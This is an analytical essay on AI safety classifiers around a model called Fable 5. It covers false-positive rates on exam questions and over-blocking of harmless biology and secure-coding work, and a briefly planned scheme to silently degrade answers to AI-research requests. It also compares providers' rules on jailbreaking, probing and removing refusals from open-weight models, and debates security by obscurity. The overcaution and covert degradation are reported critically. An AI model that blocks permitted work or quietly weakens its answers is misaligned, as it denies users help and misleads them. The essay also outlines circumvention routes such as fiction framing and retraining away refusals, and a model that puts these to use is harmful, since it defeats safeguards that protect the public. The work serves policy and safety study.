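In biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject. Earlier Claude filters had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, models of Fable 5's class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a gene-therapy virus's shell. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It estimated that waiting for a more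 precise filter would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months.

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A per-session rate can be much higher than the per-request rate. If every request had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, a session of 100 requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one flag. Rates also differ widely between users. Someone drafting advertisements might never see a fallback, while a biology teacher might see one in every session.

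A small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives an idea of the teacher's experience. The testers put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The filter blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 of 15 questions in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

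The testers concluded that the classifier didn't seem to distinguish coursework from research, since it blocked school biology more often than virology. With only 15 questions per subject, that difference could be chance. Anthropic had also designed the filter to block nearly all biology, so a high rate in both subjects is to be expected.

The filter blocked none of the 15 exam questions in computer security, but security professionals said it blocked harmless work. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking the model to write secure code triggered the safeguards. Anthropic classes secure coding as benign, so that block was a mistake by the company's own standard. After Amazon researchers reported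 a bypass in June, Anthropic added a new classifier, which flagged still more routine coding and debugging.

### How the margin narrowed

The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but it was more for patients, students and clinicians than for scientists. Anthropic said users would see far fewer fallbacks when asking about lab results, symptoms or material for a biology class. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic explained that useful and dangerous work can look the same. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

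By then the overblocking had become a running joke, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, which also mentioned users whose sessions had stopped mid-task. These false alarms may also have lost Anthropic business. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions, though this is one founder's account.

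Next, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, Anthropic promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filter than on Fable 5. Two months later, Fable 5.2 reduced them again. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testing showed about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than on Fable 5.1. Most biology research tasks still went to Opus 5.

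The two 60% cuts in cybersecurity blocks can't simply be multiplied to conclude that 16% of the original blocks remain, because the first measurement counted interventions per session in Claude Code and the second counted blocks across three products. Anthropic also described the 85% figure for biology in two ways. In August it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, and in September to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the September description is correct, a working biologist can learn almost nothing from the figure.

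Blocks can also fall because the classifier has become more accurate, the provider has decided to permit more, or users have stopped asking questions they expect the filter to block. Part of September's improvement came from a rule change that let Fable search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic continued to block the same search in compiled programs, where the source code isn't available, because attackers use that technique more often.

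Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 provides better evidence that accuracy improved. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, though still more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1's filter also flagged essentially all of a set of harmful examples. Sonnet 5's more lenient filter raised fewer false alarms but let through some of the searches of compiled programs that Anthropic wanted to block.

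### What the system does with a flag

The simplest response to a request that crosses the threshold is to refuse it. If an output filter raises the flag, the user may have read half the answer before the text stops. Refusal makes sense when any competent answer would be dangerous, but when the request is probably harmless, it denies an innocent user any help.

With Fable 5, Anthropic relied mainly on fallback, in which its apps passed a flagged request to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Fallback limits the danger if the main concern is what Fable can do and Opus can't. In Anthropic's tests of offensive cybersecurity skills, the classifiers intervened so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8.

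Fallback also changes the threshold calculation. A false alarm does less harm when the user still gets a decent answer, so F is smaller and the provider can justify flagging more requests. But an attacker also gets an answer from the weaker model, so the block prevents less harm than a refusal would, and M is smaller too. A provider therefore needs an alternative model that is good enough to help ordinary users but too weak or too well guarded to help an attacker much.

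The switch sometimes failed. The testers who used exam questions got an error message from Claude Code suggesting that their request violated the usage policy. They warned that when several AI agents work on a job together, one such error could stop the whole job. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that even when the switch worked, Claude Code recorded it in a separate log, so independent evaluators had to search the logs to find out which answers had come from Fable.

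Safeguard interventions also complicate Anthropic's own scores. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. On most other tests, an Opus model completed any task where they intervened, and its results counted towards Fable's score. Either method could mislead someone who wants to know how Fable will do on unrestricted work.

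Telling users that a request was flagged lets them rephrase it, try another tool or complain. It also lets attackers know that they need to change something. Some silent measures, such as logging a request for later review, avoid alerting attackers and don't affect the answer. In June 2026 Anthropic planned to go further by silently making some answers worse.

### The silent safeguards of June 2026

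The 319-page system card for Fable 5 described a plan for handling requests to help build frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure or AI chip design. Fable would still answer these requests, but the system would reduce the quality of its help without telling the user. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

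Anthropic listed several possible methods. The system could alter the user's prompt. It could apply a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction. It could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behavior by training a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

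Anthropic restricted this work for two reasons. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to avoid helping the companies most willing to break those terms. It was also concerned about speeding up AI development in general, although it was unsure how severe this risk was, according to a system card passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

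Anthropic explained its secrecy in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that users can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release them sooner, with very few false positives.

The backlash began within hours. Fortune (2026) reported that critics felt a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. The AI newsletter Interconnects considered the visible filters frustrating but legitimate, and criticized the hidden one.

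Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected for a different reason. He argued that if the aim was to slow AI down, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have it (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). His objection is about who has to accept the restriction, so making the safeguard visible would not answer it.

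The case against secrecy is strong even if one accepts Anthropic's aims. A researcher who received a poor answer about training a model couldn't have known whether Fable had made an ordinary mistake or the system had weakened the answer. Many people whose requests the safeguard never touched would have had the same doubt. People flagged by mistake wouldn't have known to complain, so Anthropic would have lost one of its main ways to find false positives. Outsiders would also have found it hard to check the company's claim that there would be very few false positives.

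Anthropic ended the secrecy on June 10, the day after the launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and software using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. The company amended the system card on June 11. It kept the restriction itself, citing both its terms of service and national security, and said it didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries catch up in chips and the software that runs them. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely.

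### When is a block correct?

A flag can be correct by one standard and false by another. The standard might be whether the request broke the provider's rule, whether the user meant harm, or whether the answer would have been dangerous.

If a patient had pasted in blood test results at launch and asked what they meant, Fable 5 would probably have sent the question to Opus 4.8, though the patient meant no harm and the answer would have been safe. How much harm such a block did depends on the case. The best defense of it is that Opus still answered, but if Opus missed a sign of serious illness that Fable would have noticed, the false alarm could have seriously harmed the patient. Since August, Anthropic has wanted Fable to answer such questions, so a block today would be an error under the company's own rules.

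A virologist studying how a virus mutates also means no harm, but Anthropic intends the filter to flag such requests, so removing everything the company counts as a false positive would not help this user. Reading the text more accurately wouldn't help much either, because the text doesn't show who is asking. Providers have therefore set up access programmes for vetted professionals.

For everyone else, the decision depends on how the harm of answering a dangerous request compares with the harm of blocking legitimate ones. If one in 10,000 such requests came from someone dangerous, blocking them all would be justified only if answering the dangerous one were at least 9,999 times as bad as obstructing one legitimate request. A deliberately caused pandemic could easily be that bad, but a single answer might contribute very little to one, and obstructing virologists could also lead to deaths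 by delaying a vaccine. People who agree about the filter's accuracy can therefore still disagree about whether it should block the virologist.

Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a chemist poisons a rival. The filter can't confirm that the novel exists, and attackers also present their requests as fiction, a disguise that Google's probe often missed. But the decision here doesn't have to depend on whether the user is honest. A filter that checks the answer can block a working recipe, which would be dangerous even in a real novel, and allow a scene about the chemist's nerves and the smell of the laboratory, which would be harmless even if the user had lied about writing one. The novelist loses little, because the scene doesn't depend on the recipe. A virologist, however, often needs exactly the technical details that make an answer dangerous.

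## What the rules forbid and what they allow with permission

A virologist whose question goes to a weaker model can accept the weaker answer, send a dozen versions of the question to find out which words set off the filter, disguise the question as part of a novel, or apply for access with fewer filters. The rules permit only some of these, and which ones depends partly on the company.

### Hitting, probing, circumventing and disabling

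A user *hits* a filter when it flags an ordinary request, even if the user didn't know the filter existed. *Probing* means sending requests to learn how the safeguards behave, whether or not they fail. *Circumvention* means deliberately getting an output that the provider wants the safeguards to block. *Disabling* means removing a safeguard or switching it off, with or without permission.

Suppose three people ask how a toxin damages nerve cells, and the filter blocks them all. The first, a nursing student revising for an exam, has hit the filter. The second, a researcher recording which toxins it blocks, has probed it. The third rewrites the question until an answer gets through, which is circumvention if the provider wanted to block that answer. The provider can see what each person typed and the response they got, but it has to infer why they typed it.

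Disabling a safety filter means changing the system rather than the request. This usually requires access to the deployer's settings or a copy of the model's weights, which someone chatting in an app doesn't have.

A company can forbid requests based on their purpose or their result. A ban on uninvited testing covers probing even when it fails, but a ban on bypassing filters may not, because a tester whose requests are all refused hasn't bypassed anything.

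### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, list "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" as separate forbidden uses, alongside weapons development and gambling. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits intentionally bypassing guardrails without the company's authorisation. It applies to anyone who submits text to Claude, including through another business's product, so it covers the nursing student if her study app runs on Claude, even if she has never heard of Anthropic.

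Google (2026) prohibits jailbreaking and adversarial prompting (writing prompts designed to make a model misbehave) in the general terms that also cover Search and Maps. SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI and the maker of the chatbot Grok, uses almost the same words. Microsoft (2025) counts jailbreaking as an abuse of Copilot, its consumer chatbot. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* applies to a model that people can download, so it covers removing safety measures as well as getting around them.

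| Company | Forbidden | Does this cover a test that the safeguards withstand? | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "unsolicited safety testing"; "circumventing our safeguards" | Yes | Uses that OpenAI approves case by case |
| Anthropic | To "intentionally bypass or interfere with" guardrails, for example by jailbreaking | Unclear | Prior authorisation |
| Google | "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection" | Probably | Google's own safety and bug testing programmes |
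| SpaceXSI | The same three activities; circumventing safeguards | Probably | Membership of an official red team, or official written consent |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | "prompt-based manipulation", "jailbreaking" and other abuses | Yes | None in the Copilot terms |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove" safety measures | Probably, if the tester was trying to get round them | None in the clause |

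OpenAI's wording covers the most. If a tester sends 300 dangerous requests and ChatGPT refuses every one, the tester has circumvented nothing but has still carried out unsolicited safety testing. The wording could also cover tests unrelated to filters, such as checking whether ChatGPT tells someone with chest pains to call an ambulance. The rule applies to any safety test OpenAI didn't ask for, however carefully the tester works.

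OpenAI doesn't define "safety testing" in the policy. It permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" within certain boundaries, but in the part about using its models to train other models, so the boundaries are presumably the ones on training. Comparing how well several models do algebra is clearly allowed, but comparing how often they refuse dangerous requests is both benchmarking and safety testing, and OpenAI doesn't say which rule applies.

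Anthropic's clause is less clear about whether a failed jailbreak attempt is a violation. To bypass a guardrail ordinarily means to get past it, which suggests that only successful attempts count. But one of Anthropic's examples of bypassing is "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", which a user has done whether or not the model complies.

Just measuring a filter seems to fall outside Anthropic's clause on either reading. The testers who gave exam questions to Fable 5 weren't trying to get past its filter, and a question about giraffes doesn't ask for anything harmful. If they had run the same test on ChatGPT, it would have been hard to deny that they were doing unsolicited safety testing.

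Google and SpaceXSI both name prohibited methods. Someone can engage in adversarial prompting without succeeding, so the phrase probably covers failed attempts. Google's wording leaves some room for argument because it gives adversarial prompting as an example of how users might "abuse, harm, interfere with or disrupt" its services. A tester who sent ten prompts could fairly object that they had disrupted nothing, though Google could reply that the prompts were themselves abuse.

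Some companies' rules explicitly cover attempts. Microsoft's conduct rules for consumers cover "attempting to or successfully bypassing" restrictions on its services, and give trying to jailbreak an AI system as an example. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also includes attempts to circumvent safety protections. OpenAI's policy has only "circumventing", but its *Our commitment to community safety* describes that policy as covering "attempts to circumvent our safeguards", so a user who relied on the narrower wording would be taking a risk.

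The plainest ban on probing was in the May 2026 version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses, which xAI has since replaced. It barred customers from using tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark any Services". Taken literally, this banned a company from running an automated comparison of Grok with its rivals before deciding which to buy.

The exceptions also differ in how far a tester can rely on them. xAI used to let people circumvent safeguards with its "official blessing", but now requires official written consent, so informal encouragement from an employee, which might once have been enough, no longer is. Under its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Google "may" make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, so a researcher can't know beforehand whether a study qualifies. These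 exceptions also apply to that policy, while the ban on adversarial prompting is in Google's general terms, so they may not cover it.

Microsoft's rules vary most from one product to another. Its Copilot terms forbid jailbreaking, but its rules of engagement for security testing encourage people to try to break out of "AI system boundaries" and report what they find. Testers must stay within their own tenant (their organisation's separate space on Microsoft's cloud) or other assets they're authorised to test. They must stop once they have established that a weakness exists, and they may not extract training data or model weights. Microsoft therefore encourages a business to test the model behind its own customer-service app with the same prompts that would break the Copilot terms if someone typed them into Copilot at home.

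### How much the terms differ overall

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. The researchers started with Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive, and listed each clause in a table. They then checked whether the other companies had equivalent clauses and added any that were missing from Anthropic's.

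Their overview has 15 categories. All five companies had rules against abusing the platform, and the researchers often found bans on breaching guardrails in this category. The only other categories that all five covered were illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, and child safety. Anthropic had rules in all 15 categories, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in eight and xAI in seven.

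These counts are a poor measure of how strict a company is. The researchers took the categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies, which favored those two companies, and one vague clause counts as much as a page of detail. Some of the gaps may also not be real. The overview has no entry for Google under privacy or compromising computer systems, although Google had prohibited content that violates people's privacy or facilitates malware since at least December 2024.

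Davidson and colleagues found it hard to work out which of Google's rules applied, because the company had spread them over general terms, terms for particular products and a policy on generative AI. DeepSeek had a short, loosely organised list with few specifics. OpenAI required its own approval for national security work, but they found no direct link for requesting it. They concluded that the terms would prohibit research into how easily users can breach guardrails, whether or not the researchers called it red teaming. They read documents and didn't interview researchers, so they could not establish how often the terms had stopped anyone.

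### Hard cases

Suppose a filter blocks a nurse's question about the maximum dose of a sedative. She has done nothing wrong, and Anthropic acknowledges that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". If she then truthfully explains that she is checking a prescription, she has only given the system better evidence. None of these companies' rules can plausibly be read to forbid that.

Suppose she instead passes the question off as dialogue from a play. If the block was a mistake, this isn't circumvention as defined above, because Anthropic never wanted to withhold the answer. But Anthropic's clause covers bypassing a guardrail even when the block is a mistake, so the nurse could break the rules even though they allow her to have the answer. If her question falls within Fable 5's safety margin, Anthropic intended the block, so getting around it is circumvention even by the narrower definition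 above.

It is also hard to tell whether users who ask about a model's hidden reasoning are curious or trying to circumvent safeguards. Some models work through a problem in text that the provider conceals from the user. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it emailed warnings to some people who had asked about this text, saying it had flagged their requests as attempts to circumvent safeguards. Some of them said they had only mentioned the model's reasoning.

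OpenAI's current clause is more precise. It forbids users to "attempt to extract protected reasoning" through unauthorised access, reverse engineering or circumventing safeguards. A failed attempt counts, but only if the user tried one of those methods. Asking "How did you work that out?" doesn't appear to be one. The clause is among OpenAI's restrictions on training rival models, which suggests that the safeguard protects the company's work at least as much as the public.

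Suppose an academic sends a published set of 300 harmful prompts, all plain requests with no tricks, to several chatbots to see which ones refuse. This is probing even if every model refuses every prompt. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited testing covers it. Anthropic's clause covers it if asking for something harmful is enough to break the rule, but not if the rule requires getting past a guardrail. Google could call the prompts adversarial, since the academic is testing whether they make the model misbehave, or could treat them as a scientific exception to its policy on generative AI.

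Microsoft offers the academic the clearest route. Its code of conduct for business customers has a "limited exception" that lets them generate otherwise forbidden content to evaluate and test Microsoft's generative AI services, as far as the rules of engagement permit. They may use the harmful output only for internal evaluation and reporting. The academic could presumably publish the refusal rates but would be unwise to publish the answers.

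The academic might also want help writing harder prompts. Anthropic forbids using Claude to circumvent other platforms' guardrails, so someone who has Claude devise a jailbreak for another company's chatbot could break both companies' rules. The other company's permission would resolve the problem only if Anthropic did not intend "circumvent" to include testing with permission.

When a chatbot app relies on users to report their own age, the easiest way for an adult at a campaign group to see what it tells teenagers is to enter a false age. According to *Grok and @grok on X*, a review by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents on media and technology, Grok users who report being under 18 get the default chat mode, a story time and a trivia game in voice mode, and one companion with a red panda avatar. Grok's website doesn't check ages, and its app relies on what users enter when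 they sign up.

Anthropic's clause on bypassing guardrails would not seem to cover a test in which an adult claims to be 15 and asks only what a 15-year-old might ask, for instance about dieting. Unlike a teenager who claims to be 30 to escape restrictions, the adult is asking for more of them, so it is difficult to see which guardrail they have bypassed.

Other rules would prohibit the group from posing as a 15-year-old. Microsoft requires people to give their real birthday if it asks for one when they sign up for Copilot, so lying about it is a violation whatever the purpose. Google lists creating fake accounts as a form of deceptive use. The group could avoid both problems by recruiting a real 15-year-old, but that would expose a child to whatever the chatbot said. OpenAI's rules would still forbid the test because it would be unsolicited.

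### Removing refusals from a downloaded model

Retraining an open-weight model to stop refusing requests counts as disabling a safeguard, because it removes the refusal training. Any rule against it is in the model's licence or a policy attached to the licence.

For Llama 4, Meta prohibits any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Refusal training is a safety measure in the ordinary sense, so the clause covers retraining the model to remove its refusals, even if nobody ever asks the altered model for anything dangerous. It also covers people who facilitate the removal, which could include someone who publishes a tool for it. The clause has no exception for research, so it prohibits a researcher from removing Llama's refusals to find out how much the model could then help a criminal. Someone who weakened the refusals by accident while retraining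 the model for another purpose would be in a better position, because the clause requires intent.

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a group of openly available health models, prohibits attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters", but refusal training isn't a filter in the sense used here. The policy also prohibits intentionally making the models, or models derived from them, act against the policy. This second prohibition would apply to a retrained model, but it concerns what a person makes the model do. If a hospital retrained one of these models to discuss overdoses frankly with its toxicologists, Google's wording could allow this as long as the hospital's use complied with the rest of the policy, whereas comparable wording from Meta would be a problem for the hospital from the start.

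Some models come with no such terms. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* examined the policies of 30 developers in April 2024, 12 of whom published the weights of their main models. It noted that many other developers had no use policy. Some left out restrictions because they intended their models for research and didn't want to deter people from attacking the models to find flaws. Standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 don't restrict use either, so removing the refusals from a model released only under Apache 2.0 doesn't breach the licence.

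A cloud provider may add its own rules. Microsoft says its code of conduct applies even when customers use models it didn't provide. Someone who retrains an open-weight model at home may therefore be bound only by the model's licence, but if they run the result on Microsoft's cloud, they must also follow Microsoft's code. Klyman said companies would struggle to enforce licence restrictions on open models, but he thought clear rules could still influence the many people who don't intend harm.

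### Lowering a filter with permission

A deployer that turns down an adjustable filter also partly disables a safeguard, but with the provider's agreement. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, every customer can choose how severe content has to be before the filters act. An older version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* made deployers responsible for choosing suitable safety settings and said that apps with less restrictive settings might need Google's review and approval. A publisher of crime fiction could use settings like these to allow more violence than a maker of children's games would want.

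Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Only customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply, and they must meet further requirements. A hospital group might well qualify, but a graduate student paying by credit card probably wouldn't. Customers must apply separately to change abuse monitoring, which is Microsoft's system for detecting misuse, and the criteria for turning it off are stricter for some advanced models. An approved customer may therefore have no filter blocking its requests while Microsoft still monitors them.

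The deployer takes on more responsibility when it lowers the filters. Microsoft requires customers to put "strong technical controls on inputs and outputs" in their own apps, and this duty still applies when Microsoft turns off its filters. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists safeguards, including the detection of protected text and code, that customers must leave on to keep the company's protection against copyright claims. A deployer that turns this detection off may therefore have to pay for such claims itself.

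Adjustable settings work well for violence in fiction, because the deployer can judge what suits its audience. They're less suitable for requests that could help someone attack a hospital's computers, since the provider would have to trust every deployer's judgement. For these requests, providers prefer to vet the person or organisation first.

Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, whose members can use its products with adjusted safeguards. People who follow the usage policy may still need these programs, because a filter can block work that the policy permits. Anthropic permits security research on systems that the researcher owns, systems whose owner has authorised the work, and systems covered by a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws). But Fable 5's filter was designed to block penetration testing even when the client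 had agreed to it.

Each programme has its own eligibility criteria, which Anthropic's usage policy doesn't list. To be useful, the checks must establish who the applicant is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the work. Verification doesn't remove the need for the system owner's consent. A verified security tester who breaks into a company's server without its permission still violates Anthropic's policy.

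Only approved applicants can use Claude Mythos or get OpenAI's trusted access for security research.

OpenAI also grants exceptions to its usage policy for "specific partners". It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards around that use and the partner's commitments to comply. It may require written terms, and the exception applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. A university laboratory with permission to use a model for one project can't assume that the permission covers its next project or another laboratory.

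An exception of this kind may leave the filters as they are, and a lowered filter doesn't by itself permit a use that the policy forbids. A business might therefore need both kinds of permission, though a provider can combine them. For example, Microsoft generally forbids Azure customers to use its services to identify people by their faces or voices, but it makes an exception for customers it has approved for modified filtering or monitoring, within the limits of that approval.

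Governments can get exceptions that aren't available to ordinary customers. Anthropic may agree with certain government customers on different restrictions suited to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires review and approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. Approved agencies must still keep human judgement and accountability in high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, and may not use OpenAI's tools for mass domestic surveillance.

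These arrangements make the published policies an incomplete guide to how customers use the models. Klyman warned in 2024 that companies in restricted industries might privately negotiate more permissive contracts, while regulators and the public might assume that the published policy applied. Anthropic and OpenAI now disclose that they make exceptions, which partly addresses the concern, but outsiders still can't tell from the policies what a particular agency's contract permits.

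### Permission to work and permission to test

A security professional whom Anthropic has verified may ask Claude to help find flaws in a client's network. If she then asks it to write ransomware that she doesn't intend to use, to see whether the remaining filters will stop her, she is testing Anthropic's system rather than her client's. Her verification adjusted certain safeguards so that she could do her job, but she still needs prior authorisation to try to bypass the others.

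OpenAI's exceptions also cover only the use that the company approved. Permission to study viral proteins doesn't allow a biologist to measure how often the model refuses other biologists. OpenAI can ask for that measurement, in which case the testing is no longer unsolicited.

Working access would also be of little use for many tests. Someone who wants to know how often Fable's filters block harmless biology questions can't find out from Mythos, or from a Fable account with adjusted biology safeguards, because the filters ordinary users face may be absent or set differently. The exam-question testers needed the filters everyone else had. Even Microsoft's invitation to test AI restrictions has this limitation. A customer whose filters Microsoft has turned off can try to make the model misbehave within its own tenant, but can't learn there how well the filters protect anyone else.

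## The providers' argument for forbidding probing

Anthropic and OpenAI invite some outsiders to attack their safeguards, but their rules restrict everyone else. OpenAI lists its ban on unsolicited safety testing under the heading "Protect people" without explaining whom uninvited tests would harm. Anthropic has explained more of its thinking, mostly in posts about Fable 5. Taken together, the companies' statements support an argument with five premises:

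1. No filter now in use withstands every patient attacker.
2. Each attempt, and the response to it, teaches the sender where the filter draws the line.
3. A single request doesn't show whether its sender is a researcher or an attacker.
4. A ban on probing lets the provider act on repeated attempts before one succeeds.
5. Testers whom the provider invites can find the serious flaws.

Therefore, providers should forbid uninvited probing.

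Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the risk of harm from uninvited testers outweighs the value of what they find.

### Do imperfect filters need more testers?

Providers and their critics agree that filters fail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic suspected that no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It thought someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic had an interest in saying so in June 2026, because the government had just acted on a report of a narrow bypass and the company wanted to show that such flaws were normal. But it had written much the same at launch, when the admission could only put customers off.

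Critics can reply that if every filter has flaws, more people should look for them. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) study what AI companies could learn from computer security. They point out that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack someone found. Hiding a flawed system doesn't stop a malicious person from finding the flaw.

But more testing helps only if it leaves attackers with noticeably fewer weaknesses to exploit. Suppose testers find ten weaknesses in a filter and the provider fixes them. If the filter had 1,000 to begin with, an attacker who needs only one still has 990 to choose from. If it had 12, only two remain. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for a language model, whose users can phrase a request in practically unlimited ways.

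*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* notes that there is little data on how often ordinary software is attacked after a flaw is disclosed. It cites one major exception, in which the total number of attacks grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. At that rate, half of the first year's attacks come in the first three months, but attacks continue for years, partly because many users are slow to install repairs. The provider of a hosted model can repair its filter for everyone at once, so reporting a flaw in the filter should prevent more harm than reporting a similar flaw in packaged software.

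Anthropic repaired its filter quickly after the June bypass. Within three weeks of the government's order, it had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the reported technique, and the repair increased false positives. Retraining can also block unreported variants of an attack, so reporting one bypass may help remove many weaknesses. The failure of filters is therefore as good a reason for more testing as for less, unless the testing itself helps attackers.

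### What an attempt teaches

Anthropic cited this concern in a statement, reproduced by Willison, defending the safeguard it originally hid from Fable 5's users. It also accounted for persistence in one of its tests, which gave an automated attacker 400 turns to get a model's help with a short hacking task. The attacker restarted or went back whenever the safeguards blocked it.

The classic objection to relying on secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it, a rule now known as *Kerckhoffs's principle*. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated it as "The enemy knows the system being used." In modern encryption the method is public, and only the key, a long random number, is secret. By this standard, a filter that works only as long as nobody tests it is badly designed.

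But a failed attempt reveals much more about a filter than about a good cipher. Someone guessing a number between 1 and 1,000 needs about 500 guesses on average if told only "wrong" each time, but at most ten if told "higher" or "lower". Guessing a cipher's key is like the first game with vastly more numbers, because a wrong key gives no hint that the right one is close. Probing a filter falls between the two games. A classifier learns its boundary from examples and tends to treat similar texts alike, so its response to one request is evidence of how it will respond to similar ones.

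A filter also has no equivalent of an encryption key. If a key is stolen, its owner can replace it, and everyone else's messages remain safe. What a classifier has learned to block is spread across its weights, and a text that gets past it for one user may get past it for all of them. To block such a text, the provider has to retrain the classifier or add another.

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the White House on privacy, describes conditions in which even a cipher's designers might reasonably keep it hidden. He noted that in some periods the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers sent. Disclosing a weakness in those periods helped more people exploit it without suggesting a repair. Filters may be in such a period now if no one can build one that withstands a patient attacker. Hall and colleagues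 also accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to secrecy as the main protection because it creates a false sense of security.

Swire's favorite example of a hidden defense is a pit covered with leaves. It works on the first trespasser, but not on one who has seen it or heard about it. Hiding a defense therefore works best when attackers get one try, learn little from it and can't share what they learned. Packaged software meets none of these conditions, because hackers can buy copies, attack them at home and post the results. A public chatbot doesn't meet them either, since anyone can open an account, see whether a prompt gets an answer and publish the result.

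This is a weakness of secrecy, but it also gives the provider a reason to limit repeated attempts. Suspending people who keep trying leaves more of them with little more than a first attempt. Swire also suggests moving the pits unpredictably, so that attackers can't rely on what they learned before. A provider could do this by varying its classifiers, though each new version might block harmless requests that the last one allowed. He makes an exception for surveillance, since a trespasser who passes a hidden camera learns nothing from it. Secrecy should therefore protect a provider's logging and later review better than it protects a filter whose decisions users can see.

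*Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the security specialist Adam Shostack's blog, Shostack + Friends, objected that it is hard to estimate how much an attacker learns from an attempt, and that defenders who guess too low make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment. A provider can also guess too high and forbid measurements that would teach an attacker nothing useful.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, offers a way to separate these cases. He asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, which gives four combinations. The last column applies them to filters:

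| Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Swire's name for the case | Example from filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Much | Open source | How often a filter blocks school biology questions |
| Much | Little | Military | A working jailbreak that the provider doesn't know how to stop |
| Much | Much | Information sharing | A working jailbreak that the provider can stop once it has the details |
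| Little | Little | Public domain | A well-known jailbreak that no longer works |

A ban on all probing treats every finding as if it belonged in the military row. A defender of the ban could reply that testers can't know in advance what they will find. That is true of someone hunting for jailbreaks, but someone who tests a filter with exam questions can be fairly sure they won't discover a dangerous secret.

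### Telling testers from attackers

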